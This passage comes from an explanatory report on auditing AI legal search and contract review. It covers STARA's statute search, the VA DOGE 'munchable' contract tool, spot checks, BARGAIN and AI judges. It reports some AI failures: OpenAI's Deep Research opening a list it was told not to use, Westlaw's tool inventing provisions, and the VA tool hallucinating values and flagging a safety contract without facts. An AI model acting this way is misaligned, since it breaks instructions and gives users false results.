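1. It splits the code into the smallest numbered units, then joins or divides these into pieces of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' trials, pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.
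2. It attaches to each piece the headings above it, the definitions of terms it uses, and the beginning or end of any sentence that runs across several pieces.
3. The user describes what to look for and can add examples. A language model turns this into a rubric, a detailed set of criteria to apply step by step.
4. A keyword filter picks out several thousand pieces that might be relevant. The model suggests the keywords, and the user can change them.
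5. A language model reads each of these pieces in turn and decides whether it is relevant. It gives its reasons and extracts any details the user asked for, such as the penalty for a crime.

The second step matters because many provisions are only fragments of sentences. One item in the US Code mentions cost savings from transferring agencies to "the Corporation", which has no obvious connection to reporting on its own. The beginning of the sentence, further up, requires the President to send congressional committees a plan covering several points. A definition elsewhere identifies the corporation. With both pieces of text attached, the model can classify the item as part of a reporting duty.

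Surani and colleagues measured how much each part of STARA helps by searching for federal crimes with some parts removed. A model that read the candidates as raw text found 99.0% of the known provisions, but only 58% of its results were correct. The full system found 99.8%, and 98% of its results were correct. Reading every candidate therefore accounts for nearly all of the provisions found, and the extra context mostly removes wrong results.

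Extracting the details was harder. In a sample of 50 provisions, the full system described the offense, its severity and its penalty completely and correctly for only 76% of them.

### What the keyword filter can lose

Provisions that the filter rejects never reach the model, so a better model would not recover them. Surani and colleagues write that broad filters keep nearly every relevant provision, but give no separate figure for the relevant provisions the filter rejects.

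STARA found 99.5% of the sections on the Clerk's list of reports, so the filter lost at most 0.5% of them. It may have lost a larger share of the provisions that were on nobody's list, because people searching by keyword and the filter can both miss provisions with unusual wording.

STARA lets users turn the keyword filter off, so they could test the filter directly by doing so for a random tenth of the code. If the model found 210 relevant provisions there and only 200 contained any of the keywords, the filter would have removed the other 10, or about 5%.

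The filter did lose provisions in a later test. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, ran STARA on the unemployment insurance laws of all 50 states. They used 1,647 yes/no questions based on tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand over six months. STARA missed 69 provisions, and more than a third of the misses came from two questions. One was whether a state covers more nonprofit organizations than federal law requires. States word this rule in many ways, and the filter sometimes rejected the relevant text. Other misses occurred because some states set their rules in regulations, which STARA did not search.

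### Scoring against an incomplete list

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three tasks for which people had already compiled a list. The list of reports came from the Clerk, and the list of city commissions came from San Francisco's City Attorney. Researchers at two think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, had compiled the list of federal crimes by searching for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned".

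| Task | On the human list | New finds | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 96% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 98% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 34 (33 elsewhere in the paper) | 100% | 94% |

Recall here is the share of the human list that STARA also found. The researchers first removed laws that Congress had since repealed or moved. They then reread every apparent miss and dropped the irrelevant ones.

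For the two federal tasks, a section counted as found if STARA flagged anything in it. This was generous because the Clerk's 5,778 reports come from 1,449 sections, about four per section. STARA could find one report in a section with four and still get full credit for that section.

The researchers could not use the human lists to measure precision. STARA returned 6,814 sections for the reports task, and only about 1,440 of them were on the Clerk's list. Counting the rest as mistakes would give a precision of 21%, but most of them were real duties missing from the list. So the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen results for each task by hand.

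For the reports, 48 of the 50 were right, which gives a confidence interval for precision of about 86% to 99%. The new finds in the table are STARA's total minus the number on the human list, so they include some mistakes. But even if precision were only 86%, STARA would have found more than 4,000 sections that the Clerk's list lacked.

The evidence for the 514 new criminal provisions is weaker. They make up about a quarter of STARA's results, so a random sample of 50 would contain only about 13 of them. If the one wrong result in the sample was a new find, 12 of those 13 were right, or 92%, with a confidence interval from about 67% to 99%. A separate sample of 50 new finds would have been a better test, since the provisions already on the human list needed checking least.

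In the 50-state test, STARA's accuracy was 83% when the researchers treated the Labor Department's answers as correct. They then looked up the law in all 181 cases where STARA had found a provision and the department's lawyers had not. STARA was right in 135 of them, which raised its accuracy to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%. Two of the researchers had helped build STARA, but anyone can look up the statutes they relied on.

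Many of STARA's remaining mistakes involved rules still printed in the code but no longer in force. For example, it cited a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

Afane and colleagues did not recheck questions that both STARA and the lawyers had answered no, so the 92% may still be too high. Even after the corrections, recall was 89%, well below the 99.5% or more in the earlier tests. The 50 states word their rules in many more ways than a single code does. The earlier scores may also have been too high, at least for crimes, because a list compiled by keyword contains mostly provisions with standard wording.

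### Comparison with other AI tools

Surani and colleagues also compared STARA with three commercial tools, but only on the federal crimes task. Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research search the web and write a report. Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys searches a legal database.

| Tool | Provisions found | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STARA | 1,983 | 99.8% | 98% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 14.4% | up to 89% |
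| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 113 | 7.2% | up to 42% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 4.4% | up to 88% |

The researchers ran each commercial tool three times and kept the run with the highest recall. They told the two Deep Research tools not to open the human list, and they discarded runs in which OpenAI's tool opened it anyway. Westlaw's tool returned 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of its results, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

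The commercial tools summarize a restricted number of sources, which limits their recall. STARA made its model, Meta's open Llama 3.3, read every candidate, so the model reached 99.0% even without the added context. The difference therefore doesn't mean that STARA runs on a better model. The commercial tools have probably improved since early 2025.

In the 50-state test, another commercial tool, Lexis+ AI, changed 12 of its 24 answers when Afane and colleagues asked it about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. A company can try the same thing with a few of its contracts. If the answers change when the batch gets smaller, many of the answers from the large batch are probably wrong.

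### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating the total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team lists 300 reporting duties and another team, working separately, lists 240. The lists have 200 duties in common. The first team therefore found 200 of the second team's 240 duties, or 83%. If it found the same share of all duties, its 300 must be 83% of the total:

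estimated total = first list × second list ÷ duties on both lists = 300 × 240 ÷ 200 = 360

The two lists together contain 340 different duties (300 + 240 − 200), so about 20 are on neither. The confidence interval for that estimate is about 8 to 32.

Wrong entries distort the result. If 30 of the second team's 240 entries were not reporting duties, and none of the 30 was on the first list, removing them would lower the estimated total to 315 and the estimated number missing from both lists to 5. Someone should therefore check both lists for mistakes before doing the calculation.

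A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two teams' misses are independent. In practice, a duty that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. Suppose there are 400 duties, half with standard wording and half with unusual wording, and each team finds 95% of the first kind but only 30% of the second. Each team will list about 250 duties, with about 199 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 314, so the teams will think they have missed about 13 duties when they have missed about 99.

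The estimate of the total is too low because both lists consist mostly of duties that are easy to find, which inflates the overlap. When both lists tend to miss the same items, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

STARA's recall figures depend on the same assumption. If 98% of the 1,983 criminal provisions it listed are genuine, it found about 1,943. Dividing by its recall of 99.8% gives a total of about 1,947, so STARA would have missed only four in the entire US Code. That is hard to believe, because STARA's search and the list used to test it both relied partly on keywords. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the two may therefore tend to miss the same provisions.

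The method is more convincing when people compiled one of the lists in a different way. Some states let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The Labor Department's lawyers listed 10 such states, and STARA correctly listed 14, with 9 on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 14 ÷ 9, or about 15.6. The two lists together contain 15 states, so probably at most one state is missing from both.

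A company could use the method on the 400 supplier contracts, where the AI correctly found 60 change-of-control clauses. Suppose the legal department has an old list of 50 contracts with such clauses, made when the company was considering a sale, and 40 of them are among the AI's 60. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75, a little below the true 80. Comparing the lists takes minutes, while reading a sample of the "not found" contracts takes a week. The comparison also identifies ten contracts that the AI missed. A list from a second AI model would be less useful, because models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

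### How San Francisco used the results

San Francisco's municipal code and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, the elected council, come to nearly 16 million words. The city first used STARA to list its commissions, after voters called for a review of them in November 2024. The search took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing, while doing it by hand would have cost an estimated $3,000. Two city employees spent about two hours searching part of the code, and one found 60% of the known commissions in that part while the other found 86%.

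The city then looked for every law that requires a department to write a report. STARA found 528, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The Board could change 488 of them, while most of the others were in the city's charter or tied to measures voters had approved. In June 2025, City Attorney David Chiu proposed deleting 140 and merging or cutting back another 34, or 36% of the 488 in total. One of the 140 required a report every two years on newspaper racks that the city no longer had.

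Lawyers in Chiu's office checked every result by hand and then decided with each department which reports to keep, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. The checking, consulting and drafting took about as long as they would have without AI, so the 86 cents for the commissions search is a poor estimate of the cost of a whole project like this.

The lawyers checked only what STARA had found, which was sensible here. If STARA overlooks a reporting duty, the duty stays in force and wastes some staff time, but deleting one by mistake could end a report that people need. For a company checking its contracts before a sale, overlooking a clause may be the more expensive mistake.

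The proposal was itself hard to check. On June 30, 2026, the Board postponed its vote on the ordinance, by then 362 pages long, as Waldron (2026) reports in *San Francisco supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite*. The Board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, had warned that the official summary left out some of the changes, and that she and a member of her staff had trouble working out what parts of the ordinance would change. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, resorted to running it through Claude. She supported most of the deletions but asked whether the city should still track whether women are paid the same as men.

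## The Veterans Affairs contract tool: errors visible without reading a contract

San Francisco's lawyers checked every result by hand before they proposed deleting anything. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefit programs for veterans, had 76,000 contracts to review in 30 days, a deadline set for federal agencies by a February 2025 executive order.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, arrived at the VA on March 17. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group Elon Musk then led. By the next day he had written an AI tool to pick out "munchable" contracts, his word for those the VA could cancel. A source later gave the tool's code and some of its results to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’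 Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*.

In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It had also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value could have seen the repeated figure and realized something was wrong.

### How the tool worked

The script handled each contract in three steps:

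1. It took the first 10,000 characters of the document, which is a few pages, and dropped the rest.
2. A language model extracted basic facts, such as the contract number and total value.
3. In a second pass, the model saw only the same 10,000 characters and decided whether the contract was munchable.

The model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag both work that VA staff could do themselves and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

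Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. But even a model with a small input limit can read a long contract in pieces, as STARA does with the US Code.

### Where the errors came from

The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than a summary, and procurement experts said they rarely mention DEI. The tool flagged very few contracts for DEI, but that didn't mean the VA had few DEI contracts.

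Some of the wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts. The model could read an old version correctly and still report an amount that a later version had reduced. In other cases, it picked an irrelevant number from the page, or the wrong dollar amount when there were several.

These causes don't fully explain why the same figure appeared about 1,100 times. ProPublica calls the figure a hallucination. If the model had misread each contract separately, it would probably have produced many different wrong values. A shared cause seems more likely, such as a number in a standard form or in the instructions.

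The worst decision concerned a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The contract called the lifts "critical safety devices". The model returned "not found" for every field but still flagged the contract. Its output cited a lack of evidence of direct clinical support and an assumption that the contract covered administrative services. The passage about safety may have come after the cutoff, but the script should not have prompted the model for a decision without any facts. A rule that sent any contract with a missing required field to a person, without a recommendation, would have prevented this.

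Other mistakes came from vague instructions. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It flagged more than 500 contracts for work that the instructions described as easy to bring in-house, although the VA had a hiring freeze. ProPublica also found that the instructions included corrections only for contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Corrections of this kind make a tool flag more contracts, whether or not they should be flagged.

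### The replies from Lavingia and the department

Lavingia admitted the tool made mistakes and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, other people decided what to cancel, and staff later corrected the wrong values. After a forum in Congress, ProPublica reported that the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, had described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the employees responsible for the contracts, contracting officials and senior leaders.

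A rough first list can be useful if the people who check it have enough time, but there are reasons to doubt that they did. Employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year they had sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. On February 21, officials were given less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, clear them with senior managers and report back, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), an account of a later investigation on the blog Bureaucracy Times. That is about 95 an hour, shared among several offices. When some offices missed the deadline, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

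All of this happened before Lavingia arrived, so it doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed his list. But the pressure continued through June, with at least 47 orders to justify, pause, end or reinstate contracts. Many VA employees also told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

### What happened to the contracts

It is still unclear how many contracts the VA canceled because of the tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) dates from early March, about two weeks before Lavingia wrote the code, so the tool cannot have selected those 585 contracts. By June, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had canceled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Officials may have canceled them for other reasons.

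Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. Their letter (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025) included questions about Lavingia's instructions and the use of AI. According to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026), the inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, worth about $1.1 billion. A contract action can be a single order under a larger contract.

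The 435 terminations include some from before the tool existed, so the total doesn't show how much influence the tool had. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general also found the department had generally followed the rules for ending contracts. But an official can follow those rules and still end a contract that a hospital needs.

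### Counting what the model read

A company with 400 supplier contracts could catch errors like the VA's with a few checks that cover the whole table. The first is to log how many characters the software sends to the model and compare that with the number in the file. Contracts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens contain roughly 40,000 to 400,000 characters. Under the VA tool's limit, the model would have received about a quarter of the shortest contract and 2.5% of the longest.

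Many commercial tools don't show these numbers, but a user can check the page numbers in the citations instead. If none of the citations to long contracts go past page 4, the tool is probably not reading the later pages.

Comparing the number of characters with the number of pages also helps. A bad scan of a 40-page contract might yield only 300 characters of text, so the model could process all 300 and still receive almost none of the contract.

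Checking these counts catches cut-off files and failed scans, but not out-of-date files or clauses the model missed in the text it received. The counts are also of little use for a retrieval tool, which sends the model only selected passages.

### Repeated values and empty rows

A spreadsheet can count how often each value appears in a column, and on the VA's list that count would have made $34 million stand out immediately. The 585 contracts in the March announcement averaged about $3 million each, so even one contract at $34 million would have been unusually large.

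Some values, such as a 30-day payment deadline, should repeat across contracts, but amounts and contract numbers should vary more. When the same amount or contract number appears suspiciously often, a reviewer can open two or three of those contracts, find the cause and correct the whole group.

Suppose 12 of the 400 contracts show an annual fee of $48,000 because the model copied it from a sample order form. A random sample of 299 of the 10,000 answers would miss all 12 about 70% of the time, but a count of repeated fees would reveal them in a minute. The count would not reveal wrong amounts that all differ, such as those copied from different outdated contracts.

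"Not found" answers also need counting, by column and by contract. Nearly every commercial contract names the parties, so 60 blanks in the parties column would suggest a problem with the files or the question. A low count can also be a sign of errors. Many contracts leave the annual fee to a later order form, so if the fee column has no blanks, some of the figures are probably made up.

Counting the "not found" answers in each contract would have put the ceiling-lift contract at the top of the list. If each answer independently had a 70% chance of being "not found", as in CUAD, only about one contract in 7,500 would have "not found" for all 25 answers. Real answers are not independent, but a contract with nothing but "not found" is still worth opening.

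These counts are less useful for rare clauses. If the table lists no contracts with uncapped liability, someone who expects the clause to be rare may not suspect an error.

### Comparing values with another record

USAspending, a public database of federal spending, already listed what the VA's contracts were worth, so the VA did not need AI to find out. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that the tool's makers were looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

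If the table and the database both contain contract numbers, a spreadsheet can match the rows and list every large difference in value. This would have caught a $35,000 contract listed at $34 million and many amounts from outdated versions. A row that matches nothing may have the wrong contract number.

The same kind of check exposed errors in the VA's own reports. In May 2025 the department gave Congress a list of more than 445 contracts it said it had canceled. House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts* reports that at least 80 of them had ended under the previous administration. The government's official procurement database did not show some of the others as canceled. Senate staff also searched federal databases for terminations and found more than 650, which suggests the department's list left many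 out.

The amounts were even less reliable. The department first valued the contracts it had ended at $120.9 billion, about 110 times the inspector general's figure, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. It listed one contract action at more than $21 billion when the real value was about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times writes that a dashboard miscalculated the values and that the officials who compiled the lists didn't know contracting terms. The AI tool therefore probably didn't cause these errors, but comparing a table with outside records can reveal errors whether a person or a tool filled it in.

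An outside record can also show that a reported event never happened. DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending a technology contract at the Defense Health Agency. Congress's auditors found that the agency had never terminated the contract or reduced its value, according to Defense News (2026).

A private company can compare the table with its payment records. If it paid a supplier $200,000 last year under a contract that the table values at $100,000, an amendment may be missing from the documents given to the model. If it paid a supplier that isn't in the table, someone may have forgotten to upload the contract, which none of the other checks would reveal.

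A difference between the two records is only a reason to look more closely, because they may measure different things, such as the amount spent so far and the maximum allowed. Most companies also have no outside record of clauses such as those on change of control.

### Running the job twice

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a second run is an easy way to find uncertain answers. A reviewer then checks the answers that changed.

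The example below assumes that all the questions are yes/no questions and that the model is consistent on most of them.

| How the model does on repeated runs | Answers | Wrong in first run | Wrong answers that change in second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 9,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Always wrong | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 80 |

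Another 80 answers change from right to wrong, so the reviewer has 160 to check. After that check, 220 mistakes remain. The two runs agree on 98.4% of the answers, but only 97% of the answers in the first run are right. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor measure of accuracy.

An identical second run would probably not have caught the VA tool's main errors, because the model would have received the same opening pages and the same outdated versions. It might have given a different answer about the ceiling lifts, since it had so little information about them.

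Changing something in the second run can reveal more. Lavingia could have given the model the last 10,000 characters of 50 contracts instead of the first 10,000. If it then found services for patients that it had missed before, he would have known that shortening the contracts was removing important information.

### Planting contracts with known answers

A company can also add contracts whose answers it already knows to the batch. The best ones are copies of real contracts that a lawyer has edited to include a specific difficulty, such as a clause under an unexpected heading or an amendment that changes a value. These copies have to go through the same upload and processing steps as the other files, because a test that skips those steps can't detect when they cut a file short. Someone then has to remove the test contracts from the finished table.

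A test contract with a DEI clause on page 30 would have shown the VA that the tool was cutting off the text. A contract of known value that listed several dollar amounts would have tested whether the tool extracted the right one. The department could also have included contracts for services its hospitals clearly need, such as internet access and lift maintenance. These would have revealed bad decisions that counting and database comparisons cannot detect, and might have offset the pressure to flag more contracts.

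Planted contracts, unlike the counts, test directly for false "not found" answers, and nobody has to read a whole contract to check the result. If the tool finds all 20 planted change-of-control clauses, the company can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than about 14% of similar clauses. The real contracts may be harder, so this is not an estimate of recall for the whole table.

The lawyer who writes the planted clauses can include only wording they think of, and the STAIRS searchers had the same problem. All of these checks could miss a clause with unexpected wording, so the company still needs to check a random sample of the "not found" answers, as in the Broiler Chicken protocol.

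## BARGAIN and AI judges: using one model to check another

Reading a random sample of the "not found" contracts takes about a week for a single column, so a company may want a second AI model to do the checking. One method, called BARGAIN, measures how often a cheap model gives the same answers as a costly one. Another is to have a model act as an AI judge, marking every answer in the table right or wrong, while people check a small sample of its marks.

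Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, designed BARGAIN for people who would like to run a top model on every document but can't afford to. In their tests on text with language models, the cheap model was GPT-4o-mini and the costly one was GPT-4o, at more than 15 times the price. Both are old now, but the method works with other pairs:

1. The cheap model answers the question for every document. Each answer gets a confidence score, which is the probability the model gave to that answer.
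2. The costly model answers the same question for a sample of the documents.
3. BARGAIN compares the two sets of answers and looks for the lowest score above which the models agree often enough.
4. The cheap model's answers above this cut-off stand, and the costly model handles the remaining documents.

The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement overall, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. For yes/no questions, the user can set a target for precision or recall instead. The costly model then reads only a fixed number of documents, 400 in most of the tests, and the system returns every document that scores above the cut-off. BARGAIN tries to maximize recall when given a precision target, and precision when given a recall target.

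### Why the simple version wastes samples

Suppose the target is 90% precision. The simple version draws a random sample from the whole collection, has the costly model label it and works out the precision above each possible cut-off. A sample can be lucky, so the observed precision has to beat the target by a safety margin. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average:

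safety margin = √(ln(1 ÷ risk) ÷ (2 × sampled documents above the cut-off))

With 50 sampled documents above the cut-off and a risk of 10%, the margin is 15 percentage points. Meeting a 90% precision target would therefore require an observed precision of 105%, which is impossible. Even if the costly model confirms every sampled document, the sample needs 116 documents above the cut-off to bring the margin below 10 points.

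The margin is this large because the inequality must also hold when answers are right only half the time, and results then vary far more than when answers are nearly always right. Under the zero-error calculation for spot checks, 22 checks with no errors are enough to show the same thing, because 0.9 to the power of 22 is just under 10%.

Testing many cut-offs makes matters worse, since each one is another chance to pass by luck. The simple version divides the 10% risk among them. With 20 cut-offs, each gets 0.5%, and a cut-off needs 265 results without an error to pass. Much of a random sample also doesn't help test a given cut-off, because only documents that score above it count. If a tenth of the documents do, a sample of 400 contains about 40 of them.

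### What BARGAIN changes

BARGAIN replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a test that works like a betting game. In a simplified version, a player starts with $1 and bets on each sampled document that the true precision is above 90%. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.1, and a wrong one by 0.1. If the true precision were exactly 90%, the game would be fair, because the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

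In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 10%. A player who reaches $10 can therefore conclude, with a 10% risk of error, that the precision is above 90%. This takes 25 right answers in a row instead of 116. BARGAIN's actual test also adjusts bet sizes to how much the results vary.

BARGAIN tries the highest cut-off first and works down until it reaches one it can't confirm. It can miss the target only if it wrongly confirms the first cut-off that is too low, so it doesn't have to divide the risk among all the cut-offs. Stopping there could overlook a good cut-off further down, but in the datasets that Zeighami and colleagues examined, precision rarely recovered once it had fallen below the target.

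BARGAIN also samples only documents above the cut-off it is testing. As soon as that cut-off passes, it moves on to a lower one and reuses the results.

A target for overall agreement is easier to meet than it looks, because the costly model's own answers count as correct. If the cheap model handles half of the documents, it needs to match the costly model on only 80% of that half for overall agreement to reach 90%.

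### How much it saved

One of the eight test datasets was a set of 1,000 US court opinions, and the question was whether a ruling had been reversed. The table compares BARGAIN with the simple version and with SUPG, a method from 2020. Each target was 90%.

| Target | Result measured | Simple version | SUPG | BARGAIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall agreement | Opinions the costly model could skip | 0% | 24% | 59% |
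| Precision | Recall | 40% | 76% | 84% |
| Recall | Precision | 75% | 78% | 82% |

The cheap model still has to run on every opinion. If its price is a fifteenth of the costly model's, the total bill would be about 48% of the cost of running the costly model on all of them.

Savings depended heavily on the task. The costly model could skip 48% of a set of Wikipedia discussions but at most 11% of a set of film scripts. If the cheap model's confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, no cut-off on those scores will save much.

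Recall targets are hardest to meet when few documents are relevant. Zeighami and colleagues prove that, in this situation, a method that favors high-scoring documents in its sampling and guarantees recall for every possible dataset must have low precision. In three datasets where 2% or less of the items were relevant, the version with the full guarantee had precision of 0.1% to 2.5%, so it returned almost everything. A version with a looser guarantee raised precision to between 22% and 98% by ignoring score ranges where very few items were relevant.

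A company looking for eight contracts with uncapped liability would likewise have to accept a long list of false alarms or assume that the cheap model gave none of the eight a low score.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these percentages measure agreement with the costly model. If that model misses a clause, BARGAIN counts "not found" as the correct answer. Suppose the costly model finds 88% of the change-of-control clauses and BARGAIN keeps 90% of those. Recall is then about 79%, even though BARGAIN has met its 90% target.

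The mathematics doesn't depend on where the reference answers come from, so a lawyer could replace the costly model. The method would then guarantee agreement with the lawyer, who also makes mistakes. But at half an hour per contract, the lawyer would need 200 hours to review 400 contracts.

BARGAIN also works only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. It could help determine whether a contract has a change-of-control clause, but not how long a notice period is.

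### Correcting an AI judge with human checks

An AI judge can mark yes/no answers, notice periods and fees. Suppose the company gives one all 10,000 answers and the contracts, and it flags 4% of the answers as wrong. The table's actual error rate could be higher or lower, because the judge will miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones. Its marks can also change with the wording of its instructions. Even so, most evaluation systems either treat such marks as correct or adjust them using rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

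A better approach is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. People check a random sample of the answers, and the difference between their marks and the judge's corrects the judge's overall rate. Counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, the formula is:

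corrected error rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the checked sample

Suppose people check 400 of the 10,000 answers, with these results:

| | Judge flags the answer | Judge passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People find it wrong | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| People find it right | 2 | 370 | 372 |
| Total | 14 | 386 | 400 |

People found 28 wrong answers and the judge flagged 14, so the average difference is (28 − 14) ÷ 400, or 3.5 percentage points. The corrected error rate is 4% + 3.5% = 7.5%.

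The human checks alone give an estimated error rate of 28 ÷ 400, or 7%. The judge flagged 4% of the whole table but only 3.5% of the sample, so the sample probably had a smaller share of wrong answers than the table. Correcting for this raises the estimate slightly.

The corrected estimate is also more precise. The formula for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ answers checked by people + variance of the judge's marks ÷ answers marked by the judge)

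Adding the judge to the human checks narrows the margin here from 2.5 percentage points to 2.1. Without the judge, people would have to check about 1.4 times as many answers to get the same precision.

The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it requires a random sample that wasn't used to set up the judge.

A bad judge won't bias the estimate but can make it less precise. If a judge flagged 20% of the answers at random, the margin would grow from 2.5 points to 4.7. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, usually between 0 (ignoring the judge) and 1 (using the formula above). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human checks alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8, which gives an error rate of 7.4% with a margin of 2.0 points.

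Gains in practice have been similar in size. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human-labeled shopping searches with AI marks for 60,000 others. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have achieved alone. The AI marks cost $946, but most of that was wasted, because 3,000 AI-marked searches gave almost the same result as 60,000. Beyond about 100 AI marks per human label, only more human labels made a noticeable difference.

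### Reusing a correction

Another common correction uses the rates at which the judge catches wrong answers and flags right ones. In the example, it caught 12 of 28 wrong answers (43%) and flagged 2 of 372 right ones (0.5%):

corrected error rate = (judge's rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives 8.2%. The method is attractive because the company could measure the two rates once and use them for every later table. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why that is risky.

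Suppose the company switches to a better extraction model that gets only 5% of the answers wrong. Its mistakes are also easier to spot, so the judge catches 80% of them and flags 4.5% of the answers in total. With the old rates, the formula gives an error rate of 9.4%. The company would conclude that the new model is worse.

Something similar happened in Fiedler's test on biology exam questions. Fiedler scores a judge by adding the share of right answers it passes to the share of wrong answers it catches, then subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and random marking scores 0. The same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Someone who uses the same correction for both models can therefore confidently pick the wrong one as better. A company that changes its extraction model should check a new sample of its answers by hand.

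### The most a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can at best cut the number of human checks roughly in half. It makes no difference how many answers the judge marks. The proof has four conditions:

- Every mark is either right or wrong, with no partial credit.
- People check a random sample in which every answer has the same chance of selection.
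- The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be correct on average over many samples, and it uses only the marks.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

The potential gain depends on the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks, written r:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Under the four conditions, r² can't exceed 0.5, so the gain can't exceed 2. For example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind would flag all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, giving an r² just under 0.5 and a gain just under 2.

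A judge that passes every answer also makes 100 mistakes and agrees with people 99% of the time, but it saves no human checks. A vendor's claim that its judge agrees with experts 99% of the time therefore means very little unless the vendor also reports how many wrong answers the judge catches.

In the earlier example, the judge agreed with people on 382 of 400 answers, or 95.5%, while the model got 93% of the answers right. The judge was more accurate than the model, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit for this case, which is 2 times the number of mistakes the model made, divided by the number the judge made. With 28 mistakes by the model and 18 by the judge, the limit is about 3.1. The actual gain was much smaller, because the judge missed more than half of the wrong answers.

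Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gains on two public tests. The gains were below 2 except where leading models judged a much weaker model, and were often far below 2 on the exam questions in one of the tests.

The limit matters less when checking an answer is easier than finding it. If a cell gives a notice period and quotes the clause, a judge only has to compare the two. To check a "not found" answer, the judge has to search the whole contract again, which is the task the first model may have failed. A judge is therefore likely to help least with the answers that take people longest to check.

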